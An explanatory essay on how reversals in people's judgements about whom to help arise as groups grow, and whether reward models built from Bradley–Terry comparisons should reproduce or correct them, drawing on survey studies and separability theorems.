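# Correcting or respecting reversals in people's distributive judgements when building AI training targets

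## How judgements about whom to help become a training target

A distributive judgement is a judgement about who should receive a benefit or escape a harm when not everyone can. Governments make them when they decide which treatments to fund, and transplant services make them whenever a kidney becomes available. Philosophers and economists mostly study them through small invented cases. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, describes a health manager who can fund only one of two programmes. The first would save one young adult from dying of appendicitis, and the second would prevent N young adults from becoming paraplegic.

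When N is 1, many people choose to save the life, but as N grows to a hundred and then to ten thousand, a good share of them switch to preventing the paraplegias. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 68% said that some number of paraplegias would be enough to outweigh the death. When the same people considered a version in which the N people face only a mild headache for a day, just 5% said that some number of headaches would be enough. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so we can infer little about the general public from these figures.

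A reversal occurs when a person switches from favouring one of two options to favouring the other after people join the case. Here the newcomers all join one side. Reversals can also happen when people join both sides, or when the newcomers are bystanders unaffected by the choice. Some reversals seem sensible and others seem confused, and people who study them disagree about which are which.

The disagreement has practical consequences because answers like these are on their way to becoming training data. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) built a small model of how people allocate scarce humanitarian aid. The model is meant to learn from an online study in six languages, in which each participant works through 27 dilemmas, but so far Nowak has trained it only on an artificial population with known answers. General-purpose language models already support allocation decisions without such training.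 *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared these models' fairness judgements with people's on matched scenarios and found that the models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did not easily align the models with the human answers.

Anyone who trains such a system needs a training target, which is what the training process pushes the system towards. Respecting a reversal means building the target so that the system reproduces the reversal, and correcting it means building the target so that the system does not. What either would involve depends on how human choices are turned into a target.

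### From choices to scores

People are better at recognising a good answer than at explaining what makes it good (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). So developers collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate outputs and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each output a single numerical score, with higher scores for outputs that annotators tend to pick. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into that score (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

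The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices. Suppose each output has a hidden positive strength p, and people choose output y over output y′ with probability p(y) / (p(y) + p(y′)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number at all, and a line of algebra gives:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

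In an invented example, 100 annotators choose between two recommendations, one to save a person from death and one to prevent ten cases of paraplegia, and 80 of them pick the first. The gap that reproduces this split is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Training finds this gap by minimising the average penalty, where the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The average penalty is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and falls to 0.50 at 1.39. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.65, because the penalties for the 20 dissenting choices are now so large.

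If the second recommendation instead involves a thousand paraplegias and only 40 of the hundred still save the one, the best-fitting gap is ln(40/60), about −0.41. The sign has changed, so the scores now contain the majority's reversal. In practice, developers have comparisons for only a small sample of cases and rely on the reward model to generalise, rather than fitting every pair separately. The model's score for fifty thousand paraplegias may therefore not be based on any human answer about a group that large.

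Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and general health, and each participant judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the 8,092 choices. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a strength of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission had 0.236, which implies that people would favour the healthy one about 81% of the time.

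Every question compared one patient with one other, so Freedman and colleagues used the resulting strengths only to choose between solutions that gave the same, maximal number of transplants. If the strengths were added up, one healthy young patient (1.0) would outweigh four otherwise identical patients with cancer in remission (0.94 in total), but not five. No participant had made such a judgement. A Bradley–Terry strength measures how reliably people pick one profile over another, and Freedman and colleagues warn that a strength four times as high does not mean that saving that patient is four times as important.

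*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that research on kidney allocation, including studies later than this one, has found a good deal of diversity and instability in individuals' raw choices.

### From scores to behaviour

Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A second term in the objective penalises the language model for drifting too far from where it started. In Halpern and colleagues' account of the ideal case, where this optimisation fully succeeds, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

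Suppose a model starts out giving each recommendation half the time. With β at 1, training on the hundred annotators' first comparison leaves it recommending saving the one person 80% of the time, as the annotators did. With β at 5, the odds become 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024 to 1, and the model recommends saving the one 99.9% of the time. In the version with a thousand paraplegias, the same β leaves it recommending this about 12% of the time. Training has turned the annotators' shift from 80% to 40% into a nearly complete reversal, which is a good reason to care whether the shift was a mistake.

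Some methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this method still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. They add that the formula assumes people's choices contain no cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, but that real people's choices do contain them.

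Learning from comparisons is also only one stage of modern training. Lambert describes another, in which developers reward a model for solving problems with verifiable answers, such as those in mathematics. This doesn't help with the question of whom to save because, as Nowak puts it, "on real preference data there is no answer key." Besides people's choices, developers have moral theory to draw on.

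### Four standard views of distribution

Utilitarians rank outcomes by total welfare. A gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it.

Prioritarians think a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, though never infinitely more. They care about how badly off that person is in absolute terms, not relative to anyone else.

Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by comparing the second worst-off, and so on up. Under this rule, no gain to better-off people, however large or widespread, makes up for a loss to the worst-off.

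Egalitarians hold that inequality between people is bad in itself. In the usual version, pluralist egalitarianism, they weigh inequality against total welfare and accept some of it if people gain enough.

Suppose one person has a severe illness, several others have a milder one, and there is only enough money to treat either the first person or the others. The figures are levels of welfare.

| | The one person | Each of the others |
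|---|---|---|
| Treat the one | 81 | 64 |
| Treat the others | 16 | 81 |

Treatment is worth 65 to the one and 17 to each of the others. A utilitarian would treat the one rather than three others (51 in total), but would treat four others (68) rather than the one. A prioritarian needs a rule for how much extra weight to give the worse off, and a simple rule is to take the square root of each level. This turns 81, 64 and 16 into 9, 8 and 4, so the one gains 5, each of the others gains 1, and it takes six others to outweigh the one. Under leximin the number of others doesn't matter, because the worst-off person is at 64 if the one gets treatment and at 16 if not.

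An egalitarian might score an outcome by taking average welfare and subtracting half the average gap between two people drawn at random (allowing the same person to be drawn twice). With six others, treating the one scores slightly higher, at 64.3 to 63.8, but with seven, treating the others scores higher, at 65.8 to 64.3.

| Number of others | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
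| Utilitarian | the one | the others | the others | the others | the others |
| Prioritarian | the one | the one | the others | the others | the others |
| Egalitarian | the one | the one | the one | the others | the others |
| Leximin | the one | the one | the one | the one | the one |

Different weights would move the switching points, and could put the prioritarian's above the egalitarian's. But on three of the four views, people should reverse at some number, so a reversal is not in itself a sign of a mistake.

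Those three views also recommend a switch when the lesser harm is tiny. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe a chronic ailment that lasts from age 20 until death at 80 and is so mild that it takes away only a thousandth of a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by how healthy it is) each year. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, which is utilitarian in form, a thousand such cases are as bad as the death of one 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived in good health to 80. A Norwegian committee proposed giving a large health burden three times the weight of a small one, which would raise the figure to three thousand.

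Most people do not seem to think this way. Luptakova and Voorhoeve analysed the answers of 389 people in the UK, who first chose between curing 100 patients of a fatal disorder and curing 100 patients of something less severe. Those who put the fatal disorder first then said how many of the other patients it would take to make the two programmes equal. When the lesser condition was a minor nail disease, 71% of respondents said that no number would be large enough. For paraplegia only 13% said so. (Another 39% had already given paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority at 100 each, so they never faced a growing number.)

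A person who would switch for enough paraplegias but never for nail disease fits none of the four views. Utilitarians, prioritarians and pluralist egalitarians switch in both cases, and followers of leximin switch in neither.

People's judgements about income show a different misfit. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) discuss a study in which 620 students compared lists of incomes, such as (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list transfers one unit from the middle person to the second-poorest. If the numbers are read as welfare levels, a utilitarian would rank the lists equally, while the other three views favour the second. Yet only 47% of students accepted the principle behind such transfers when it was shown in numbers, and 33% when it was described in words. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that some students focused on the poorest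 person, whose income stays at 1 while the second-poorest person's rises from 4 to 5. That would breach separability, the principle that people who fare the same in both outcomes should not affect the ranking.

A developer could still fit one of the standard views to people's choices and accept an imperfect match. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) proved that a computer can learn a decision-maker's rule from comparisons between lists of welfare levels, provided the rule belongs to a family called power means. The rules in this family differ only in their exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the utilitarian's average, and lower exponents give more weight to the worse off, until in the limit only the worst-off person counts. But whatever the fitted exponent, the rule switches for both paraplegias and headaches or for neither.

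Every target in that family therefore overrides at least one common pattern in people's judgements. In the limit where only the worst-off person counts, the trained system would save one life rather than help any number of paraplegics. A utilitarian target keeps people's switch to helping the paraplegics when there are enough of them, but it also switches to relieving headaches when enough people have them, which about 95% of Voorhoeve's respondents rejected. A more flexible reward model could copy people's answers, along with any errors behind them. Designers therefore have to decide whether the training target should copy or remove the changes in people's answers that occur as more people are added to the case.

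## Four ways a judgement can change when people are added

A person's judgement can reverse when people are added to the side not favoured at first, to both sides, or as bystanders. A person can also choose in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These four patterns break different principles, and a developer who treats them alike may correct a pattern that most moral theories allow.

The reversals discussed here occur when the people in the case change. Economists and psychologists use "preference reversal" to mean a reversal that occurs when the options stay fixed but the way of asking changes. In the standard example, a gambler picks the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. Amiel, Cowell and colleagues (2003), in *Preference Reversals and the Analysis of Income Distributions*, looked for the same mismatch in judgements about incomes.

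### More people on one side

In a one-sided switch, a person changes sides after people are added only to the side they did not favour at first. For example, someone who first favours saving one life may switch to preventing paraplegias when there are ten thousand to prevent.

The switch conflicts with leximin, because it leaves the worst-off person worse off than necessary. It also conflicts with other rules of absolute priority, such as a rule that lives always come before limbs. But it fits any additive view, which scores an outcome by adding up one term for each person. Each person added to a side increases that side's total, and at some number it exceeds the other side's. An additive view has trouble accounting for a refusal to switch at any number, which is how most of Voorhoeve's respondents felt about headaches.

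Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, tested whether students would switch their choice as beneficiaries were added one step at a time. They put six situations to economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück in Germany between 1989 and 1994, and to 67 students from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1997–98. In every situation, one person or group is worst off whichever option is chosen. Option x helps them, and option y helps someone better off. After each of the first three choices, another better-off beneficiary is added to y, so each student answers four questions. They coded each choice of x as 0 and each choice of y as 1. A student coded 0000 chose to help the worst off every time, one coded 0011 switched at the third question, and one coded 1111 favoured the better off from the start.

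In situation 1, a small society can spend some money on teaching a severely disabled person basic skills, so that they depend less on others in daily life, or on giving a highly intelligent child a good education in languages and science. By the fourth question, the same money would educate four children.

In 1989 and 1990, 303 students in four Osnabrück cohorts answered the questions. Depending on the cohort, 58% to 72% always helped the disabled person and 20% to 32% switched to the children as their number grew. Another 6.5% to 9.7% chose the child in the first question, but a few of these later wavered, so only 3.6% to 8.6% chose the children all four times. A common explanation for switching was that more people would now get help.

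The other situations gave very different figures. The table shows the percentage of students who always favoured the worst off and the percentage who favoured them at first and then switched. The Osnabrück columns give the range across the four cohorts.

| Help for the worst off, or the alternative | Osnabrück, always | Osnabrück, switched | Baltic, always | Baltic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
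| 1. Disabled person, or gifted children | 58–72 | 20–32 | 3 | 52 |
| 2. Famine relief in Africa, or the environment at home | 30–46 | 6–26 | 12 | 30 |
| 3. Dialysis machines, or vitamins | 45–57 | 15–26 | 22 | 37 |
| 4. Dialysis machines, or Bordeaux wine | 96–100 | 0–3 | 73 | 26 |
| 5. Clothing for the poor, or Bordeaux wine | 86–90 | 9–12 | 52 | 42 |
| 6. Workers' basic rights, or a loan to rebuild the economy | 55–74 | 9–24 | 15 | 43 |

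Situations 3 and 4 have the same kidney patients on one side. Up to a quarter of the Osnabrück students stopped favouring the patients once enough groups needed vitamins, but almost none did so for wine drinkers. So students' willingness to switch depended heavily on what the added people would gain.

In situation 2, between 34% and 51% of the German students preferred the environmental programme from the start, even though the alternative was to feed starving people. Gaertner and Jungeilges point out that the students were not neutral judges, since they would enjoy the cleaner environment themselves. The questionnaire also did not specify the size of each group, so the students could not simply compare the number of people in each.

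The Baltic students put much less weight on the disabled person. Only 3% helped her in all four questions, and 34% stopped helping her as soon as a second child was added. Gaertner and Jungeilges link this to the Soviet period's neglect of disabled people and to a strong wish to catch up economically. But the sample was small, and the students answered in English, which may be why more of them gave sequences that are hard to interpret, such as 0110. The comparison is decent evidence that the switching point varies between groups, but weaker evidence about why it varies.

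### Why these switches do not count against separability

Separability concerns people who fare the same in both outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the new children in situation 1, who each do better under y. A student who responds to them is responding to people affected by the choice between outcomes.

A simple additive model easily fits the answers. Suppose a student values helping the disabled person at d and educating each child at c. The student then favours the disabled person as long as d is greater than c times the number of children.

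- If d is less than c, the answers are 1111.
- If d is between c and 2c, they are 0111.
- If d is between 2c and 3c, they are 0011.
- If d is between 3c and 4c, they are 0001.
- If d is more than 4c, they are 0000.

In each of the four Osnabrück cohorts, between 96% and 100% of the answers to situation 1 follow one of these five patterns, as do 79% of the Baltic answers. Students who never switched also fit the model, because the questions stopped at four children and some of these students might have switched at ten or at a thousand.

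Gaertner and Jungeilges had in mind a different kind of rule, based on ranks. It puts every person's position under both options in a single order from worst to best, numbers the positions from 0 at the bottom, converts each number into a weight, and adds up the weights for each option. If the weight is the square root of the number, helping the disabled person wins the first question by 2.41 to 1.73. When the second child is added, helping the children wins by 4.24 to 4.15. This is the pattern 0111 again, but the rule breaks separability, because a bystander would take up places in the order and so change everyone else's weights.

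The same answers therefore fit both a separable rule and a non-separable one. A developer who only adds people to one side of each comparison cannot tell from the answers whether an additive reward is good enough.

In situation 2, between 3% and 15% of each Osnabrück cohort answered 1110, which no additive model of this sort allows. These students favoured the environmental programme three times, then switched to famine relief when another group joined the environmental side. Their answers violate monotonicity, the requirement that a judgement should not move against the change in the case. Gaertner and Jungeilges suspected a misunderstanding or a last-minute change of heart, and the students offered little explanation.

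Ahlert and Schwettmann, in *Allocating health care resources*, tested several monotonicity requirements in a medical setting. They asked 162 German students to imagine being a physician and divide a fixed amount of treatment time between two patients, in 16 problems. Each patient had a health level between 0 (death) and 100 (perfect health) and gained a fixed number of points per unit of time. In the first problem, the patients started at 40 and 10, and the healthier one benefited twice as much from each of the 30 units available. Giving that patient all the time would have maximised total health, but under 6% of students did so. The most common answer, chosen by 44%, gave 10 units to the healthier patient and 20 to the sicker one, so that both gained equally.

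When more time became available, the students generally made sure that neither patient got less than before. They responded less consistently to severity, mostly ignoring a moderate change in one patient's starting health but reacting to a large one. No hypothesis did well at predicting how they would respond when a treatment became more or less effective.

There were always two patients, so none of the four kinds of reversal could occur. But about a third of the students who gave a written explanation described a conditional rule, such as equal time unless one patient is much sicker, and students mostly followed the rules they described. Someone with such a rule can change their answer abruptly without being confused. Also, 62% wrote that no patient should go untreated, and about 95% of all the students' choices respected this. An either-or question, like those of Gaertner and Jungeilges,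 gives people no way to express that view.

### Bystanders

In a bystander reversal, a person changes which option they favour when newcomers are added, even though the newcomers fare the same under either option. Suppose a clinic can afford only one of two plans for its patients Ana and Ben. Plan X would leave Ana's welfare at 5 and Ben's at 6, and plan Y would leave Ana's at 4 and Ben's at 8. Then a third patient, Carl, arrives, whose welfare will be 10 under both plans.

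The egalitarian score from the previous section (average welfare minus half the average gap between two people drawn at random) gives plan X 5.25 and plan Y 5.00 before Carl arrives, and 5.89 and 6.00 afterwards. The ranking reverses because the score amounts to a weighted average whose weights depend on rank. Starting from the worst off, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 with two people and 5 to 3 to 1 with three. Ana therefore counts three times as much as Ben before Carl arrives but only five-thirds as much afterwards, so Ben's gain of 2 now outweighs Ana's gain of 1.

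This reversal violates separability. Utilitarians, prioritarians and followers of leximin would all reject it, so the four standard views split differently here than they do over the one-sided switch. An additive reward cannot reproduce the reversal, because Carl's term is the same under both plans and cancels out. A scalar reward that scores the outcome as a whole can reproduce it, as the egalitarian score just did, but only if the case description mentions Carl.

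The evidence that people judge this way is indirect. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of income inequality*, asked 1,108 students in four countries which of two income lists was more unequal, (4, 8, 9) or (5, 6, 10). They then added two people with an income of 7 to each list and asked about (4, 7, 7, 8, 9) and (5, 6, 7, 7, 10). Of the students, 57% gave the same answer both times, as separability requires, and 41% did not. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, repeated the test on about 130 Polish students, and roughly half changed their answer.

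These figures probably overstate how many people care about bystanders. The students could also answer that two lists were equally unequal, so some of them only switched between that answer and calling one list more unequal. Jancewicz noticed that the lists in each pair are mirror images, so subtracting every number in one from 14 gives the other. Some students saw this in the short lists, called them equal, and missed it in the longer ones. The question was also about inequality, not about whom to help. Someone could easily think that Carl makes a group more unequal without thinking that he affects what the clinic owes Ana.

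Jancewicz's interviews give some support to Schokkaert and Tarroux's explanation of why students rejected the transfer in the list (1, 4, 7, 10, 13). Some interviewees objected that it left the poorest person, who took no part in the transfer, further behind the others. But some just liked the even spacing of the original numbers.

Larger studies of incomes suggest that the weight people give to an income depends on its rank. For *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020) recruited 6,882 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant made ten choices between two societies, usually of seven people including themselves. In the main version, the participant's own income was the same in both societies, and the other incomes varied at random without changing anyone's rank.

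Participants were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a society if its poorest member had more than the other society's poorest member. They were about 11 points less likely to choose it if its richest member had more, and about 8 points less likely if the person just above them in income had more. The remaining incomes had no measurable effect. The poorest and richest members' incomes still mattered when Fisman and colleagues raised the number of people to nine, and when participants' choices could lead to small real payments. With real payments, however, the effect of the person just above faded.

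Taken literally, these weights imply bystander reversals. Imagine that you earn $60,000 and must choose between two societies. In society A the poorest person earns $20,000 and the richest $150,000, while in society B they earn $15,000 and $100,000. Everyone else earns the same in both. Most people should choose A because its poorest person earns more. Now add someone who earns $10,000 to both societies. The lowest incomes are now equal, the gap between $20,000 and $15,000 is at the second-lowest rank, which hardly anyone responded to, and the lower top income favours B.

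Fisman and colleagues never added a person in the middle of a choice, so this is an extrapolation. Participants might well have kept caring about the person on $15,000. In one version, the researchers replaced the individual incomes with histograms, which show how many people fall into each income band. The effect at the bottom was then no longer statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that many participants read the height of a bar as an income. This is a problem for collecting judgements about large populations, because thousands of people are hard to display without some such summary.

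*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) reports a web experiment with a representative sample in France. An extended Gini formula, in which the weight of an income depends on its rank, matched people's judgements better than a utilitarian formula did. This again suggests that people's judgements are not separable, but a better overall fit does not directly show anyone changing their judgement because of a bystander.

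### People added to both sides

A two-sided reversal occurs when adding people to both sides changes someone's answer, even though they would favour the same side as before if they judged the added people alone. Suppose a doctor would save one person's life rather than a thousand people's fingers, and would save a second person's life rather than ten people's arms. Faced with both choices as a package, the doctor saves the fingers and arms and lets the two people die.

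An additive reward cannot represent this change in judgement. If the first life scores 3 points more than the fingers and the second life scores 2 points more than the arms, the two lives together must score 5 points more than the fingers and arms together. A scalar reward can represent the change if a package's score doesn't have to equal the sum of its parts' scores.

But the doctor must either give up separability or have cyclic preferences. A third package would save the first life and the ten arms. It differs from saving both lives only in the second pair of groups, so under separability the doctor should prefer saving both lives. The third package differs from the fingers and arms only in the first pair, so the doctor should prefer the third package to the fingers and arms. Yet the doctor prefers the fingers and arms to both lives.

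Philosophers discuss this pattern mainly as an objection to limited aggregation, the view that smaller claims may add up against a larger one only if each is strong enough compared with it. The objection comes from *Always Aggregate*, a 2018 paper by the philosopher Joe Horton. As *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* summarises it, every such view leads to one of two awkward results. Either a winning group can gain more and stronger claims and then lose to a group that has gained fewer and weaker ones, or two losing groups can together beat the two winning groups combined. That second paper disputes that either result is fatal.

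### Cycles

Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a ship's captain carrying medicine that three islands need. Without it, the only inhabitant of island A will die, the 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and the 1,000,000 people on C will each lose a finger. If the captain believes in limited aggregation and can reach only A and B, he may sail to B, because losing an arm is serious enough to count against a death. If he can reach only B and C, he sails to C. But if he can reach only A and C, he sails to A, because losing a finger is too minor to count against a death, however many people lose one.

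Each step from A to B to C replaces a harm with a milder one that far more people suffer. The captain accepts both steps but rejects moving from A to C. This breaks transitivity, the principle that anyone who favours B over A and C over B should also favour C over A.

No scalar reward can reproduce a cycle among the same three outcomes, because B would need a higher score than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C. (If the third island did not exist in each two-way choice, the outcomes would differ from one choice to the next, and a scalar reward could score them separately.)

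Suppose 73% of annotators choose B over A and 73% choose C over B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's score is then 1 higher than A's, and C's is 1 higher than B's. C's score must therefore be 2 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 88% choose C over A. If 73% instead choose A over C, and the training data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores for all three outcomes are identical. The model then predicts an even split for every pair and reproduces none of the annotators' three majority choices.

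For a developer, then, what matters about a reversal is which kind of reward can reproduce it.

| Kind of reversal | Principle broken | Can an additive reward hold it? | Can any scalar reward hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided switch | Leximin and other rules of absolute priority | Yes | Yes |
| Bystander reversal | Separability | No | Yes, if it takes the bystanders into account |
| Two-sided reversal | Separability, or else transitivity | No | Yes, unless the person's choices also form a cycle |
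| Cycle | Transitivity | No | No |

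## Separability and adding up value person by person

A bystander reversal is a mistake if separability is a sound principle, but otherwise it may express a real value, such as a dislike of inequality. This matters for training targets because separability, with a few milder assumptions, implies that outcomes must be ranked by a sum with one term per person.

### What separability rules out

Economists first studied separability in consumers' preferences. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* describes a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle when she has none, because the car won't run. Her preferences are not separable, because her ranking of the car and the bicycle depends on how much gasoline she has, even though that amount is the same whichever she chooses.

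The same idea applies to people if we replace quantities of goods with levels of welfare. Divide a population into two groups. Let a and b be two possible lists of welfare levels for one group, and let c and d be two possible lists for everyone else. Under separability:

(a, c) is at least as good as (b, c) exactly when (a, d) is at least as good as (b, d).

This has to hold for every way of dividing the population and for all levels of welfare.

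In a new example, plan x leaves Ana and Ben at 6 each, and plan y leaves Ana at 2 and Ben at 13. Carl fares the same under both. On a rank-weighted view, a plan's value is three times the lowest level, plus twice the middle level, plus the highest level.

| | Plan x | Plan y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl at 20 | 3×6 + 2×6 + 1×20 = 50 | 3×2 + 2×13 + 1×20 = 52 | y |
| Carl at 0 | 3×0 + 2×6 + 1×6 = 18 | 3×0 + 2×2 + 1×13 = 17 | x |

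As in the earlier clinic example, Carl's place in the order changes how much the others count. When Carl is at 20, Ana counts triple and Ben double, but when Carl is at 0, Ana counts double and Ben once. The ranking switches when Carl's level passes 11.

A prioritarian who adds up square roots gives Ana and Ben a combined 4.90 under plan x and 5.02 under plan y. Carl adds 4.47 to both totals if he is at 20 and nothing if he is at 0, so y ranks higher either way. A prioritarian who cares more about the worse off might use fourth roots, which favour x by 3.13 to 3.09, again whatever Carl's level. Prioritarians can therefore disagree about which plan is better, but Carl's level doesn't change how any of them ranks the two.

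A scalar reward can reproduce this reversal too, but an additive reward cannot. A second argument shows why, and it also works for more complicated patterns. The two winning outcomes are (2, 13, 20) and (6, 6, 0), and the two losing ones are (6, 6, 20) and (2, 13, 0). Ana is at 2 in one winner and 6 in the other, and the same is true of the losers. Ben's 6 and 13 and Carl's 0 and 20 also each appear once among the winners and once among the losers. An additive reward must therefore give the winners and the losers the same total. But if each winner scored higher than the loser it was compared with, the winners' total would be higher. Root and Sadler (2026) use this kind of counting in *A Theory of Network Games Part I* to test whether a player's preferences in a game have an additive form. They show that in general the test may need very long lists of comparisons, but under some technical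 conditions four comparisons are enough to reveal a violation.

### From separability to a sum

Suppose a ranking of outcomes for a fixed population meets four conditions:

- It is complete and transitive, so it ranks every pair of outcomes and contains no cycles.
- It is continuous, so gradual changes in people's welfare never produce a sudden jump from better to worse.
- It is separable for every group of people.
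- At least three people's welfare makes a difference to it.

There is then a function for each person that turns their welfare into a number, such that one outcome is better than another exactly when its numbers have a larger sum. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960. The functions are also nearly unique. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) gives a version in which only the unit and zero point can be chosen freely.

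If the ranking is also impartial, the same function g applies to everyone. The result is utilitarianism if g is a straight line and prioritarianism if g rises more and more slowly. The theorem therefore does not determine how much extra weight the worse off should get.

The proof builds a measuring scale from judgements that two outcomes are equally good. We write outcomes as (Ana, Ben, Carl) and start with everyone at 0.

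1. Pick a small improvement for Ana, from 0 to a₁, and call it one unit.
2. Find the improvement for Ben, to b₁, that would be exactly as good on its own, and do the same for Carl, to c₁. Continuity guarantees that these levels exist if Ana's improvement is small enough.
3. By separability, swapping one person's unit for another's makes no difference, whatever the level of the person left out. So (a₁, b₁, 0), (a₁, 0, c₁) and (0, b₁, c₁) are equally good, and each is worth two units.
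4. Find the level a₂ at which Ana alone would be worth two units, and likewise b₂ for Ben.
5. Check that the scale is consistent. If it is, (a₂, b₁, 0) and (a₁, b₂, 0) should both be worth three units. Raising Ana from a₁ to a₂ is as good as raising Carl from 0 to c₁, so the first outcome is as good as (a₁, b₁, c₁). Raising Ben from b₁ to b₂ is also as good as raising Carl from 0 to c₁, so the second outcome is as good as (a₁, b₁, c₁) too.

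Repeating the procedure with smaller and smaller units fills in the scale. A complete proof takes more work. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) describes further stages that compare people's scales and join the scales for separate pairs into one. It develops this theory in a language that lets a computer check each step.

Step 5 needs Carl as a common yardstick for Ana and Ben. With only two people, separability is too weak for this step, because it requires only that the ranking of Ana's possible levels not depend on Ben's level, and vice versa. Any view on which it is always better for someone to be better off meets this requirement.

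A formula from Bergstrom shows that a ranking for two people can be separable without being additive. Applied to people, it scores an outcome as Ana's level, plus Ben's level, plus Ana's level times the square of Ben's. The outcomes (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If the ranking were additive, those two ties would force a third, between (1, 2) and (8, 0), but these score 7 and 8. For two people, Debreu's theorem needs an extra condition, called double cancellation, to guarantee the third tie.

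The rank-weighted view also passes the separability test when there are only two people. Therefore, if an experiment's cases never include more than two people, participants cannot make a bystander reversal, even if they would readily make one in cases with more people.

Twenty people form more than a million groups, but not every group has to be checked for separability. The economist Terence Gorman proved that when two overlapping groups are separable, so are their overlap and their union. Checking 19 overlapping pairs (the first and second person, the second and third, and so on) is therefore enough. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails for a weaker kind of separability, under which bystanders can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it. A rule that ranks plans only by how the worst-off person fares has this weaker property. Under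 this rule, plan x ranks higher when Carl is at 20, and the plans tie when he is at 0.

Someone can accept separability and still avoid a sum by rejecting another condition, such as continuity. Leximin is separable, but Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson point out in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005) that it is not continuous. Leximin ranks (5, 100) above (5, 6), but if the 5 in the first outcome falls by any amount, however small, it ranks the second outcome higher.

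Broome (2017), in *The Separability Theorems*, a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, warns that the published proofs also rely on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. They assume that every combination of welfare levels is possible, so Ana could be at any level whatever Ben's level is. This is doubtful if Ana's welfare depends partly on how she compares with Ben.

### Changing a bystander and adding one

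Debreu's theorem applies to a fixed population, so it covers a change in Carl's welfare but not his arrival. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, distinguish three principles about people who are equally well off in both outcomes:

- **Same-number independence**: their welfare does not affect the ranking of outcomes with equally many people.
- **Utility independence**: their welfare does not affect the ranking even if one outcome has more people than the other.
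- **Existence independence**: neither their welfare nor their existence affects any ranking.

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate the differences with a parent who has a disabled child. In outcome x, the parent spends extra resources on this child. The parent then has a lifetime welfare of 6, and the child has 5. In outcome y, the parent has a second child and spends the resources on that child instead. The parent and the second child then each have a lifetime welfare of 6, and the first child has 0, the level of a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Euclid, who is long dead, has the same lifetime welfare in both outcomes.

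Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare. If Euclid's level was 4, the average is 5 in x and 4 in y, so x is better. If his level was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so y is better. Average utilitarianism therefore violates utility independence. But it satisfies same-number independence, because when the number of people is fixed, the outcome with the highest average also has the highest total.

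A ranking can also depend on whether Euclid existed but not on his welfare. Suppose a view adds up everyone's welfare but subtracts 9 points for each person after the fourth. With one Euclid, y has four people and scores 1 point more than x, however well he lived. Then historians discover that Euclid had an identical twin who lived equally well. Outcome y now has five people and loses 9 points, so it scores 8 points less than x.

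In the clinic, the choice between plans does not affect who exists, but Carl's arrival raises the number of people from two to three. Same-number independence still permits a reversal, because it allows a different function g for each population size. Someone could add up the square roots of people's welfare when there are two people and the fourth roots when there are three. They would then favour plan y before Carl arrives and plan x afterwards, whatever his level of welfare. No single additive reward fits both rankings, even though each ranking is additive.

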